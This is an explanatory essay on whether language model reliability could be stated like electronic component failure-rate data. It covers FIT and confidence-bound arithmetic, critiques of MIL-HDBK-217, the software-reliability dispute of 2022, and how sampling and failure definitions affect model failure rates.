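# Can language model reliability be specified the way component reliability data is?

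## How component reliability figures are produced and how well they hold up

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. The prompt is the text that a user or another program gives it to work from. Most services pick each next piece partly at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. Because of this process, called sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out tasks with many steps.

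Companies build language models into larger products, roughly as they build chips into circuit boards. A chip usually comes with a published failure rate, the test conditions behind it and a confidence level, which engineers use to calculate how often the whole board will fail. A comparable reliability datasheet for a language model would state how often the model fails, under what conditions, with what uncertainty and for how long the figures stay valid. To judge whether anyone could fill it in, it helps to know what a chip's published failure rate means and how well such rates have predicted failures in the field. Their predictions have been less accurate than an outsider would probably expect.

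### Failure rate, FIT and mean time to failure

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. Exposure is measured in hours of operation for a chip, and would more likely be measured in tasks for a language model. Good electronic parts fail so rarely that engineers express their failure rates in failures in time (FIT). One FIT is one failure per billion device-hours, where a device-hour is one device running for one hour. A million devices running for a thousand hours each accumulate a billion device-hours, as do a thousand devices running for a million hours (114 years) each.

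Nobody can run the second experiment, and treating it as equivalent to the first assumes that a part is as likely to fail in its hundredth year as in its first month. Engineers know this is false over the whole life of a part. They traditionally describe how the failure rate changes with the bathtub curve. The rate starts high, while parts with manufacturing defects fail (infant mortality), then stays low and level (useful life), and rises again as the surviving parts wear out. Published failure rates cover only the useful-life period. *Reliability Guidelines on Failure Rates for Space Electrical, Electromechanical, and Electronic (EEE)* (Kosinski, Schow and colleagues, 2024), written for the Aerospace Corporation, traces the curve to a seventeenth-century study of human mortality. Engineers borrowed it in the 1940s and 1950s to describe vacuum tubes.

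On the flat part of the bathtub curve, the failure rate λ is constant, so the chance that a part survives t hours is e^(−λt). The mean time to failure (MTTF) is 1/λ, so a part rated at 10 FIT has an MTTF of 100 million hours. If a board needs all of its parts and they fail independently, its failure rate is the sum of theirs, because the survival probabilities multiply and the exponents add. Component rates are published largely because they can be added in this way.

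### From a heated test to a published figure

Under ordinary conditions, a maker would need to test a 10 FIT part for 100 million device-hours to expect one failure, so makers heat the parts so that they fail sooner. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* sets out one chip maker's procedure, and a standard qualification test supplies the numbers for it. According to Chen's NASA slides, *Statistical Interpretation of Life Test* (2023), JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards body, asks for 77 devices from each of three production lots to run for 1,000 hours without a failure. That makes 231 devices and 231,000 device-hours, here at 125 °C.

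The next step turns hot hours into ordinary ones. Many of the processes that destroy a chip run faster at high temperature, and the Arrhenius equation from chemistry describes by how much:

A = exp[(Ea/k) · (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

A is the acceleration factor, the temperatures are in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant. Ea, the activation energy in electronvolts (eV), measures how strongly the process responds to heat. For a test at 125 °C, field use at 55 °C and an activation energy of 0.7 eV, Analog Devices gives A = 77. One hour in the oven counts as 77 hours in the field, so the 231,000 device-hours count as about 17.8 million.

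Dividing failures by hours would now give a failure rate of zero, which nobody believes. Makers instead compute an upper confidence bound, by a method that yields a value above the true failure rate in a stated share of cases: 60% of the time at 60% confidence, 90% of the time at 90%. The formula is

λ = χ² / (2 · N · H · A)

where N is the number of devices, H the hours each one ran, and χ² a value from the chi-square distribution that depends on the confidence level and on the number of failures. With no failures, anyone can check the result by hand. If the true rate were λ, the chance of seeing no failure in T device-hours would be e^(−λT). The 60% bound is the λ at which this chance has fallen to 40%, which works out at 0.916/T. For 90% confidence the chance has to fall to 10%, and the bound is 2.303/T. At the test temperature, Chen gets 3,967 FIT and 9,968 FIT. Dividing by 77 gives about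 52 FIT at 60% confidence and 129 FIT at 90% for a part in use at 55 °C.

Semiconductor manufacturers usually publish failure rates for 55 °C at 60% confidence, with 90% or 95% for some critical systems, according to Vigrass's *Calculation of Semiconductor Failure Rates*, a guide to the method as the chip maker Intersil applied it. The 60% level is lenient, because a part whose true rate was exactly 52 FIT would pass this test without a failure two times in five.

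The published 52 FIT is therefore an upper limit, and when nothing fails, that limit depends only on how much testing the maker did. In worked examples by Kosinski and colleagues, a diode from onsemi had gone through 6.9 billion equivalent device-hours with no failure, for a rate of 0.133 FIT. A programmable chip from AMD had gone through about 83 million, also with no failure, for a rate of about 11 FIT. The chip's rate is about eighty times the diode's because the diode had about eighty times the hours, so the two figures are not evidence that the chip is less reliable. Analog Devices warns alongside its own formula that small samples produce "artificially high" rates.

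The same arithmetic weakens a check that Kosinski and colleagues report. The maker of a memory chip had given them a figure of 27 FIT. There was some suspicion that this was optimistic, so 150 of the chips were tested for 720 hours at three temperatures. None failed, and the formula returned 27.2 FIT, as it would for any part that got through a test of that size without a failure. The guidelines nonetheless treat the maker's figure as vetted. The test did rule out a much worse part, since about nine of the chips should have failed at 270 FIT.

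A reliability datasheet for a language model could likewise give a bound where no estimate exists, provided the reader can tell whether each figure is a bound or an estimate. Tests of models count tasks instead of hours, which changes the formula more than the logic. A single failure would also raise such a bound substantially. If one of the 231 devices had failed, the bounds would have risen to about 114 and 219 FIT.

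The acceleration factor is more open to doubt than the statistics. When no part fails, the test doesn't show which process would have destroyed the parts first, so the maker has to assume an activation energy. Vigrass lists values from 0.3 eV for some oxide defects to 1.3 eV for charge injection. For a test without failures, Vigrass uses 1.0 eV by default, while Analog Devices uses 0.7 eV. Chen also calculates a case at 0.3 eV, where the factor drops to 6.46.

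| Assumed activation energy | Acceleration factor, 125 °C to 55 °C | Bound at 60% confidence | Bound at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 6.46 | 614 FIT | 1,543 FIT |
| 0.7 eV | 77 | 52 FIT | 129 FIT |
| 1.0 eV | about 500 | about 8 FIT | about 20 FIT |

All three rows describe the same 231 devices over the same six weeks, in which none failed. The confidence level accounts for sampling error but not for this choice.

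When parts do fail, the engineer can at least learn something about the mechanism. Vigrass works through a test of 600 parts at 150 °C for up to 3,000 hours, with two failures. One came from a photoresist flaw (activation energy 0.7 eV), which the heat accelerates 148-fold, and the other from an oxide defect (0.3 eV), which it accelerates only 8.5-fold. The estimated failure rate is 107 FIT at 60% confidence and 218 FIT at 95%. The oxide defect accounts for nearly all of it, because with less acceleration the same test represents far fewer hours of ordinary use. If both failures had been photoresist flaws, the rate would have been about 24 FIT at 95%.

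Makers often print the MTTF as well. For 52 FIT it is 19 million hours, or some 2,200 years, which is not an estimate of how long the chip will last. Each device in the test ran for 1,000 hours, equivalent to just under nine years at 55 °C if 0.7 eV is right. The rest of the figure comes from pooling the hours of 231 devices and assuming that the failure rate stays constant forever, as on the flat part of the bathtub curve. By the same method, if one in a thousand of a town's thirty-year-olds dies each year, their mean time to failure is 1,000 years. Even if the failure rate did stay constant, 63.2% of parts would fail before reaching the MTTF.

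Chen addresses lifetime more directly. At the test temperature and with 90% confidence, 231,000 failure-free device-hours support the claim that 95% of such parts will last 0.59 years and half will last 7.94 years. Both figures still assume a constant failure rate. The proper use of that rate is in planning for a large fleet. Taking the 60% bound at face value, an operator running 100,000 of these chips all year at 55 °C should allow for about 45 failures.

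### Reference conditions and conversion factors

A rate at 55 °C is of limited use to someone who runs the part hotter, at a higher voltage, in a vehicle. IEC's *Electric components* (2017), a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission that engineers know as IEC 61709, deals with this through reference conditions: the stated stresses under which a published failure rate holds, chosen to be typical of what parts meet in most applications. A user then converts the rate to other conditions by multiplying:

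λ = λ_ref · π_U · π_I · π_T · π_E

Each π is a conversion factor, here for voltage, current, temperature and environment. The factors that apply depend on the kind of part, and relays and switches have additional factors for how often they switch and their electrical load. Rates from different makers can be compared because they all refer to the same baseline.

The standard's conversions hold only within the functional limits the maker specifies for the part, and only during the part's useful life. Above its rated voltage, for example, a part may fail by a process that the voltage factor doesn't cover, and using a larger factor would not account for it. The standard also contains no base failure rates, so it can only convert a rate the user supplies.

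The technical report *Electric components* (IEC TR 63162, 2025) supplies generic failure rates in FIT at those reference conditions, for organisations that have no data of their own. IEC ranks an organisation's own data first, then the manufacturer's, and handbook data last. It also cautions that a failure rate is not an intrinsic property of equipment, since operators, maintenance, measurement methods and differing definitions of failure all change it. If two organisations can disagree over whether a relay has failed, they will find it harder to agree on whether a paragraph of text has.

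Kosinski and colleagues use the same multiplicative method in the spacecraft guidelines to estimate the failure rate of a ceramic capacitor. They start from a base rate of 2 FIT and multiply by 2.655 for temperature, 1.230 for capacitance, 1.072 for voltage, 0.100 for quality and 0.500 for spaceflight, which gives 0.350 FIT. The temperature and voltage factors have some basis in physics, but the quality factor depends on a judgement about the manufacturer's "pedigree", which they admit is subjective. The traditional quality factor for a commercial part is 10, which would have given 35 FIT. The choice of quality factor therefore changes the result a hundredfold, far more than the temperature and voltage factors do together.

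### How handbook predictions fared

That traditional value comes from MIL-HDBK-217, the US military's handbook for predicting the reliability of electronic equipment and for decades the dominant source of failure rates. Peter, Das and Pecht (2015) recount its history and criticize it at length in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, an appendix to a US National Academies report. The handbook's compilers fitted curves to field failures, derived a constant base rate for each type of part, and added factors for conditions such as temperature, quality and environment. The 1965 edition used a single rate, 0.4 failures per million hours (400 FIT), for every monolithic integrated circuit. Because military contracts often cited the handbook, contractors had little freedom to use anything else, and other sources of failure rates gradually disappeared.

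The best-known failure involved memory chips. The 1973 edition had a model that fitted 4K memories, but when engineers extrapolated it to 64K, it predicted a mean time between failures of 13 seconds. A 1979 revision patched the problem. The formula had summarised how past parts behaved and carried no information about parts sixteen times as large built by better processes. In one comparison that Peter and colleagues reprint, the handbook took roughly five to eight years to cover new devices, while commercial products such as computers and phones have a life cycle of two to five years. A product could therefore reach the end of its life cycle before the handbook had failure rates for its components, and language models are replaced even faster than those products.

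The assumption of a constant failure rate was questioned early. Test data from the early 1960s seemed to show failure rates that kept falling, but the handbook's defenders dismissed the results as anomalies. In 1971 another set of semiconductor data showed rates falling for many thousands of hours. In response, two industry standards extended the period of infant mortality, one to 10,000 hours and the other to 100,000, which is more than eleven years. That is longer than most products stay in service, so calling the decline infant mortality explains little. Peter and colleagues consider the constant-rate assumption a fatal flaw, because a real part degrades in several ways at once, each with its own distribution over time. Chen points out that the error is less serious when the true rate is falling, because the constant-rate figure is still an upper bound. The more serious problem is wear-out,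 when the figure is too low and gives no warning that failures are rising.

Even perfect failure rates for parts would not account for most system failures. Peter and colleagues cite two surveys of electronic systems in which parts caused 22% of failures (Denson, 1998) and 16% (Pecht and Nash, 1994). Most of the rest came from design, manufacturing, and a mixed class that includes management and software, though it is disputed whether a program has a failure rate at all. Parts had earlier caused a larger share, about half of the failures in certain avionics systems around 1971. That share fell as components improved, so the handbook's part failure rates covered a smaller fraction of failures.

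Comparisons with field data support this, and the errors run in both directions. For fourteen commercial and avionics products, the measured mean time between failures ranged from 0.54 to 12.2 times the prediction, and twelve of the fourteen did better than predicted. For US defence systems, Jais and colleagues (2013) found the opposite, with predictions 1.2 to 218 times the demonstrated results. The comparison is not quite fair, because the handbook predicts failures of parts, while field records count whatever stopped the equipment. That difference could explain the overly optimistic predictions, but not the pessimistic ones, which were off by as much as a factor of twelve.

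Morris, a proponent of the handbook, conceded in 1990 that it "is not intended to predict field reliability" and does poorly at it in absolute terms. Its defenders held that its purpose is to compare designs on a common scale. This defence is reasonable in principle, since biased predictions can still rank designs correctly. Peter and colleagues reproduce a 1987 test of military radios from nine vendors that shows how the handbook ranked them.

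| Vendor | Predicted mean time between failures (hours) | Observed (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 811 | 98 |
| B | 1,269 | 74 |
| C | 1,845 | 2,174 |
| D | 2,000 | 624 |
| E | 2,000 | 51 |
| F | 2,304 | 6,903 |
| G | 2,450 | 472 |
| H | 2,840 | 1,160 |
| I | 3,080 | 3,612 |

Vendors D and E had identical predictions, but one radio lasted twelve times as long as the other. The predictions still give some indication of how the radios rank. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.5, though with only nine radios that could well be chance. A buyer who went by the predictions would have chosen three other radios ahead of the best one. Jais and colleagues calculated rank correlations for a wider set of defence systems and concluded that the predictions could not support comparisons between systems.

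The handbook can still be defended more narrowly, as a way to compare two variants of one design, such as one with more cooling and one with less. Kosinski and colleagues still recommend it for roughly that purpose early in a project. Even these comparisons can mislead, because the handbook's formulas treat steady temperature as the main stress a designer can reduce, when repeated heating and cooling often causes the failure.

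Telcordia SR-332, which Bell Communications Research developed for telephone equipment, kept the handbook's type of equation and improved the statistics. It gives a 90% upper bound on the failure rate and lets users combine the generic figure with their own laboratory and field data by Bayesian weighting. It also meets the criteria for identifying uncertainty and confidence levels in IEEE 1413, a standard for presenting predictions, while MIL-HDBK-217 meets neither. Its predictions seem to be more accurate too, though still imprecise. In one study of cooling fans, the error in predicted mean time between failures was 70 to 300% with SR-332, compared with 469 to 663% with the military handbook.

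Peter and colleagues want to replace the whole family of methods with physics of failure. The analyst lists how and where a part could fail, such as by fatigue in a solder joint under repeated heating. The analyst then chooses a model for each failure process, enters the materials, geometry and loads with their variation, and computes how the probability of survival changes over time. This produces a distribution of times to failure for each mechanism and its location, which a designer can act on in ways that λ alone does not allow.

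Advocates of physics of failure acknowledge its limits. The results carry model error, and it is hard to combine several stresses or to combine many competing mechanisms into one figure for a complex system. Most importantly, the analyst must know how the part will be used, and often does not. Pecht has published on physics of failure since the early 1990s, so he may have a stake in the critique's claim that the method is scientifically superior, but the objection to the handbook does not depend on that claim. A counterpart for language models would need a similar catalogue of the mechanisms by which a model goes wrong, with a usable theory of each.

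### Field data first

Practice has changed slowly. The US Army told its buyers to keep MIL-HDBK-217 out of solicitations and General Motors banned it in 1996, but 80% of respondents to a 2008 survey were still using it. Kosinski and colleagues, whose guidelines come from a working group across the US space industry, accept that it "produces incorrect failure rates". They prefer records from hardware in orbit, if there are enough hours, followed by ground life tests and then handbooks and their modernised variants, with surrogate data or expert judgement filling any remaining gaps. They say handbook calculations will never accurately predict true reliability and should serve as a figure of merit for comparing options.

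The guidelines' main example is an invented circuit card with 100 components. Its predicted failure rate is about 20,800 FIT using MIL-HDBK-217 alone, but about 190 FIT using the best available source for each part. Much of the difference comes from four chips that bridge between two kinds of data connection. Each is assumed to have 200,000 logic gates, far beyond the range of the handbook's tables. Extrapolating those tables gives 4,796 FIT per chip, which the guidelines call "ridiculous". This is the same problem that produced the 13-second memory. The four chips make up 92% of the old total, and without them the gap between the two methods shrinks from a factor of 110 to about 19. Some of the remaining gap also looks doubtful, because the "traditional" figure for nine of the ten types of integrated circuit is exactly ten times the new one, which suggests a blanket multiplier rather than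 separate calculations.

The new total, like the old one, has a weak point in its figure for the bridge chips. Their maker had published no life-test data and gave a figure of 31.2 FIT by telephone. After a correction for spaceflight, the four chips account for about 55% of the card's modernised failure rate.

Life tests have limits, especially for newer chips. Heat does not speed up every type of failure. A system-on-chip, which puts several kinds of circuit on one piece of silicon, heats unevenly, so testing it in an oven does not reproduce the conditions of use. The smallest transistors may fail in the oven for reasons that would never arise outside it. Suppliers can also shape their data without meaning to deceive. Some publish results only for a moving window, such as the last five years, which excludes earlier failures. Others may have originally taken their figures from MIL-HDBK-217.

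Records from orbit avoid these problems but have others. Operators keep some failures secret, telemetry often cannot show which part failed, and a fleet with no failures again gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. No one has tested the 190 FIT figure, because the card does not exist. Kosinski and colleagues list as future work a comparison of the old method, the new method and the in-orbit record of a known programme.

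## Whether software and language models have a failure rate

A chip's failure rate describes a population of chips that differ slightly because of variations in manufacturing. Heat and current wear them down, and each chip fails at a different time. Engineers call such failures random. Copies of a program do not vary in this way, and they do not wear out. Daniels and Tudor (2022) point out in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that software does not suffer from corrosion, fatigue or fungus. When a program fails, the cause is a design flaw that has been in every copy from the start. Such failures are systematic, meaning that they recur whenever the triggering conditions recur.

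The 231 chips in a qualification test give 231 separate chances to observe a failure. If an engineer runs 231 copies of a program on the same input, they all succeed or all fail, so 230 of the runs add no information. Spares are also less useful for software, because a second copy of a program fails on the same input as the original, whereas a second chip will probably still work when the first one burns out.

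Having another team write the same program helps less than one might hope. Daniels and Tudor cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which the separately written programs were each extremely reliable, yet several failed on the same test substantially more often than expected. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) argue that programming errors come from human reasoning rather than from the laws of physics, as physical failures do, and that there is little basis for assuming different people make their mistakes independently.

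On this view, a program has no obvious failure rate. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, write that software reliability is in this sense "meaningless", because a program either meets its specification or does not. Its reliability would be 1 or 0, and neither number is much use to an engineer adding up failure rates for a whole system.

### Why fixed flaws cause unpredictable failures

Butler and Finelli qualify this by noting that a program's errors arrive unpredictably because its environment sends it unpredictable inputs. Similarly, a pothole damages every car that hits it fast enough, but a town can still estimate how many cars it will damage next month.

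Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, blames some of the confusion on the word "systematic", which describes how a flaw produces a failure, not when failures occur. According to Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, an assessor doesn't know which inputs trigger a failure or which inputs will arrive. Studying the program helps identify the inputs that trigger failures, but even someone who knew every flaw could not say when a user would next run into one.

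The critics accept much of this. In a mailing-list exchange, Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, agreed with Tudor that the environment is random and the software is not. Tudor replied that software therefore has no reliability. They disagree partly about words, since a program can have a failure rate in a particular use even if it can't have one on its own.

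To put a number on it, an assessor needs an operational profile: the kinds of request a system meets in use, with how often each occurs. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system handles the next request from that profile wrongly. For a program that always gives the same output for the same input, it is

probability of failure on demand = Σ P(x) · F(x)

The sum runs over all possible requests x. P(x) is the probability that the next request is x, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses an equivalent function, whose value depends only on the input, to represent systematic software failure. P accounts for all the uncertainty about the next request.

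Suppose two companies use the same payroll program, and its only flaw is that it miscalculates the pay of anyone who changes jobs in the middle of a month. If such cases make up 2% of requests at the first company, the program's probability of failure on demand there is 0.02. If they make up one request in 10,000 at the second, the probability there is 0.0001.

Chip standards adjust for differences in use with conversion factors for temperature, voltage and other stresses. No one has equivalent factors for software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that software failures come from specific combinations of events, not from too much of some identifiable stress. To work out how often the payroll program would fail under a new profile, an assessor needs to know how often it fails on each kind of request, not just the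 overall figure of 0.02.

If requests are independent and each fails with the same probability p, software can have a failure rate in the same units as a chip, and much of the chip arithmetic carries over. Statisticians call such a sequence of requests a Bernoulli process. On average the first failure comes at request number 1/p, the counterpart of a chip's mean time to failure. A control program that runs K times an hour fails about K · p times an hour. At one run per second and a p of one in a billion, its failure rate is 3,600 FIT.

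### Flaws that appear once in 5,000 years

The number of flaws in a program is a poor guide to how often it fails, because some flaws cause a failure every year or two and others almost never do. In 1984 Adams used a large database of problem reports to estimate how long each flaw in nine IBM software products would take to cause a failure. Littlewood reprints the results, with the flaws grouped into eight classes. The table shows the results for the first product, with the share of failures calculated from the other two columns.

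| Average time for one flaw to cause a failure | Share of flaws | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,580 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 158 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 19 months | 0.7% | 42.5% |

About a third of the flaws belong to the 5,000-year class, and removing all of them would cut the failure rate by less than 1%. The two most active classes contain fewer than 2% of the flaws but cause about two thirds of the failures. In a similar example from Zhao, fixing a single five-year flaw reduces the failure rate ten times as much as fixing a hundred 5,000-year flaws.

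In Adams's data, the nine products have similar distributions of flaws, with roughly a third of each product's flaws in the class that causes failures least often. But for an equal number of flaws, the same calculation gives the eighth product about three times the failure rate of the fourth. Almost all of the difference comes from the two classes that cause failures most often, which hold 2.5% of the flaws in the eighth product and 0.4% in the fourth.

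Debugging also brings diminishing returns, because the flaws that cause failures most often tend to appear and get fixed first. In Littlewood's figures for a command and control system, the program had run for 6,380 seconds in testing by its 40th failure, and the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds. By the 130th failure, testing time had grown nearly twelvefold, to 74,364 seconds, but the estimate had grown less than fourfold, to 1,054 seconds.

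If a program has a flaw that appears on average once in 5,000 years of use, and 5,000 customers run it, the flaw will appear somewhere about once a year. A popular language model handles so many requests that even very rare flaws will turn up regularly. Whether they matter depends on how bad the resulting failures are.

Counts of a language model's failures need the same caution. People trying to make a model misbehave choose hard or suspicious prompts because those expose the most flaws. Zhao calls this debug testing, as opposed to acceptance testing, which tests the system as if it were already in use. Five hundred harmful answers from debug testing help people fix the model, but they don't give the probability that a user will see one. Zhao considers benchmarks made of deliberately difficult tasks closer to debug testing. Incident reports rarely record how much the system was used, so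 Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use them to classify causes but not to calculate rates.

### The dispute of 2022

Daniels and Tudor published their paper in January 2022, and Littlewood and Strigini answered it in May. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Tudor's company, D-RisQ, makes a tool for verifying software by formal methods, the proof-based approach that his paper with Daniels recommends. Littlewood had been publishing statistical models of software failure since 1973.

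Daniels and Tudor accept that each run of a program either succeeds or fails, but they call it "unwarranted" in most cases to assume that the probability of success is the same on every run. One reason is that most programs store information from earlier runs. They imagine a program with a counter that goes up by one on each run and can't exceed 65,535. The program works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when the counter wraps round to zero. A tester who had watched every earlier run would have been very confident in the program.

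The environment changes as well. In another of their examples, a program mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020. From those hours, the method that chip makers use would give a 90% upper confidence bound of about one failure in 15,000 hours, or less than a 0.2% chance of failure on the following day, when the program was certain to fail.

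Daniels and Tudor also question whether a million copies running for an hour are equivalent to one copy running for a million hours, the assumption behind pooling device-hours for chips. Running many copies for an hour doesn't show that any of them will run for a second hour without failing. Flaws also cluster in particular components. In a numerical library that Hopkins and Hatton studied, typically 80% of the components had no known defect, so a failure in one component makes further failures there more likely.

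They cite in support DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, under which the rigour of a program's development does not imply any failure rate. The standard also leaves out methods of predicting reliability because the available ones did not give results "in which confidence can be placed". This helps their case less than it seems to, because the passage they quote concerns predictions from development metrics, such as a program's structure or the rate at which its developers find defects, and does not cover tests on requests drawn from an operational profile. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends such testing and lists how many failure-free demands are needed to support a given reliability claim.

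Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, reply that the objections mix up misuse of the method, the choice of model and a lack of evidence. They call the leap-year case a textbook mistake, because tests of a date-dependent program must sample all the dates on which it will run. They agree that a constant p is not always appropriate, but consider it reasonable for a nuclear reactor's protection system, where demands may be a year apart. A large literature covers models that relax this assumption for other cases. Their *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (1997), written for the European Space Agency, already explained how to handle stored state.

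Ladkin and Littlewood describe one way of doing so. The assessor treats everything that enters the program between one reset and the next as a single request. A program that detects a rapid rise in temperature has to store earlier readings, but the whole series can count as one input. This would work for the counter if somebody restarted the program every day and it never got near 65,535 runs. If nobody ever restarted it, the single request would last as long as the program was in use, and the tester would have seen only part of it. Ladkin and Littlewood raise a similar difficulty with operating systems. One run lasts from start-up to shutdown, the same sequence of inputs will rarely recur, and they can't see how anyone would show that future use matched past use.

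The answer to the leap-year example is correct, but it assumes that the assessor knows the date matters. Daniels and Tudor say that such dependencies are very hard to identify, and Ladkin and Littlewood's own paper supports them. The developers of one program assured its assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals in any way, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

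The clustering of flaws is a weaker objection. The formula adds up failures over requests, so the result is the same whether the failing requests pass through two components or ten. But clustering matters if similar requests arrive together, because their failures then also arrive together and the runs are no longer independent.

In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) argues that Daniels and Tudor's examples break the conditions for using the Bernoulli model. Daniels and Tudor could accept that, since their complaint is that real programs rarely meet those conditions, though they make an exception for a simple safety interlock that stores nothing. The dispute is therefore mostly about how many real systems come close enough to meeting the conditions.

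Both sides also accept that testing can't establish the failure probabilities of about one in a billion that aviation authorities ask for. Littlewood and Strigini maintain that testing can support more modest claims, as it did for the Sizewell B reactor's protection system.

Daniels and Tudor would rely instead on formal methods, backed by testing, and on good development practice. They observe that in nearly 30 years no airliner in passenger service has been lost because software developed to DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the standard, failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini respond that this is also an informal statistical argument, and that a good record after decades of use is not the same as having high confidence in a new system before it enters service. They accept that past successes under the standard could give a rough probability that the next aircraft type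 will meet its target. They expect that this probability alone would almost certainly still imply too high a chance of catastrophic failure, but that evidence from testing and operation could then lower the estimate. The record also excludes losses caused by faulty requirements. Daniels and Tudor acknowledge that in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes the software did what its requirements specified.

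### Sampling and shared weights

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. The weights do not wear out, and every copy of a given version has the same ones. If training has left the wrong date for a treaty in the weights, every copy is liable to give that date. To this extent the model's failures are systematic, like those of any other program.

Sampling adds randomness. A model may get the treaty right in seven answers out of ten, so F(x) can no longer be only 0 or 1. In its place the formula needs q(x), the probability that the model fails on request x, which can lie anywhere between them:

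probability of failure on demand = Σ P(x) · q(x)

The random numbers usually also come from a program, and someone who fixed its starting value could often reproduce the answer. But users don't choose or see that value, so the outcome is effectively random to them.

The new formula can give the same total for models that behave very differently. Suppose model A always fails on 1% of requests and never on the rest, while model B fails 1% of the time on every request. Both have a probability of failure on demand of 0.01. If a user asks three times and takes the majority answer, model B's failure probability falls to about 0.0003, assuming all the wrong answers agree. Model A's stays at 0.01 because its failures are entirely systematic. Real models are presumably somewhere in between, so a datasheet that gave only the total would not show how much asking again helps.

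Some of Daniels and Tudor's objections are easier to answer for a language model than for much ordinary software. In most services, the model's weights do not change as people use it, and the conversation so far is part of the text it receives. If each task starts in a fresh chat with no memory of earlier ones, the model comes fairly close to the interlock that stores nothing. Zhao warns that requests may still share retrieved documents, cached data or an underlying incident. If they do, 2,000 test results can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones.

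The changing environment remains a problem. A model that correctly names a country's prime minister can become wrong after an election, even though the model has not changed. An operational profile also covers only ordinary use. Attackers choose their requests to cause failures, so their success need not follow the same probabilities, as Zhao points out.

Formal proof is much less of an option for language models, since a proof needs a precise statement of what the program should do. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* that language models have no specification, and that people usually identify their failures informally, as factual errors or departures from what an expert would answer. Anyone who wants a general failure rate for a language model will therefore have to estimate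 it statistically.

### Reliability over a number of tasks

The American National Standards Institute defines software reliability as the probability of failure-free operation for a specified time in a specified environment. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues adapt this definition by replacing the time with a number of tasks, because a language model works on request rather than continuously. The model's reliability, R(n, π), is the probability that it completes the next n tasks without failure, where the tasks are drawn independently from the operational profile π. A task may take several prompts, as long as they serve one goal.

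If p is the probability of failure on one task, then

R(n, π) = (1 − p)^n

If a model fails each task independently with probability p, its chance of getting through n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which corresponds to e^(−λt) for a chip. A model that fails on 1% of tasks has about a 90% chance of getting through 10 without a failure, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. To have a 90% chance of getting through 1,000, it could fail on only about one task in 10,000.

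Nobody knows p exactly, and putting a best estimate into the formula gives the wrong answer. Suppose an assessor thinks p is equally likely to be 0 or 2%. Putting the average, 1%, into the formula gives a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure. The correct figure is the average of the two reliabilities, 100% and 13%, which is about 57%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore use the whole range of plausible values of p in their calculation, and their method also accounts for different domains and patterns of use.

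They limit their definition to tasks that start afresh. When a language model keeps a memory between tasks, or works as an agent whose earlier actions affect later ones, they accept that the tasks are no longer independent and require a different kind of statistical model. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) uses a hidden Markov model for that case, a standard statistical tool for systems that move between states an observer can't see directly. The chance of failure can then depend on the current state, so one value of p no longer has to cover every task.

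## What counts as a failure and who judges it

Every formula for a failure rate assumes that someone can tell a failure from a success. This is usually easy with a chip, because its datasheet sets limits for measurable quantities such as supply current and switching time, and a part outside those limits has failed. Nobody supplies such limits for a language model. A tenant who asks one about the notice period in a rental contract may get the wrong number of days, or the right number without an important exception. The model may also decline to answer, word its answer so badly that the tenant misreads it, or recommend something illegal. Two assessors could report quite different failure rates for the same thousand answers, depending on which of these outcomes they counted as failures.

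A datasheet would have to define failure before giving a reliability figure, and specify which person, program or model judges whether an output is a failure. Software testers call this judge the oracle.

### Responses, tasks and conversations

For a narrow service, such as one that sorts emails into categories, the natural unit is a single response. A customer-support model's work is harder to divide into units. In Zhao's example, a billing dispute may take several exchanges to resolve. The assessor then needs rules for conversations without a clear result, such as those where the customer gives up, the model passes the case to a human, or the conversation reaches its length limit.

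The failure rate can be several times higher when failures are counted per task rather than per criterion. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the company Surge AI, has 100 tasks about long professional documents and 1,275 criteria for the answers, or nearly 13 per task. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and compares models, runs its own version and counts an attempt as a success only if the answer meets every criterion, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 31% of attempts, according to the firm's *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). If the model met each criterion equally often and independently of the others, it met about 91% of them, which gives a failure rate of about 9% per criterion, compared with 69% per task.

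Partial credit causes a different problem, because nobody can work out a failure rate from the resulting score. AutomationBench tests agents on office work that runs across several business applications. Artificial Analysis scores each task as the share of objectives the agent completed, or zero if the agent broke one of the task's rules. GPT-6 Astra also scores 69% there. It may have finished 69% of the tasks and made no progress on the rest, or it may have left about a third of every task undone.

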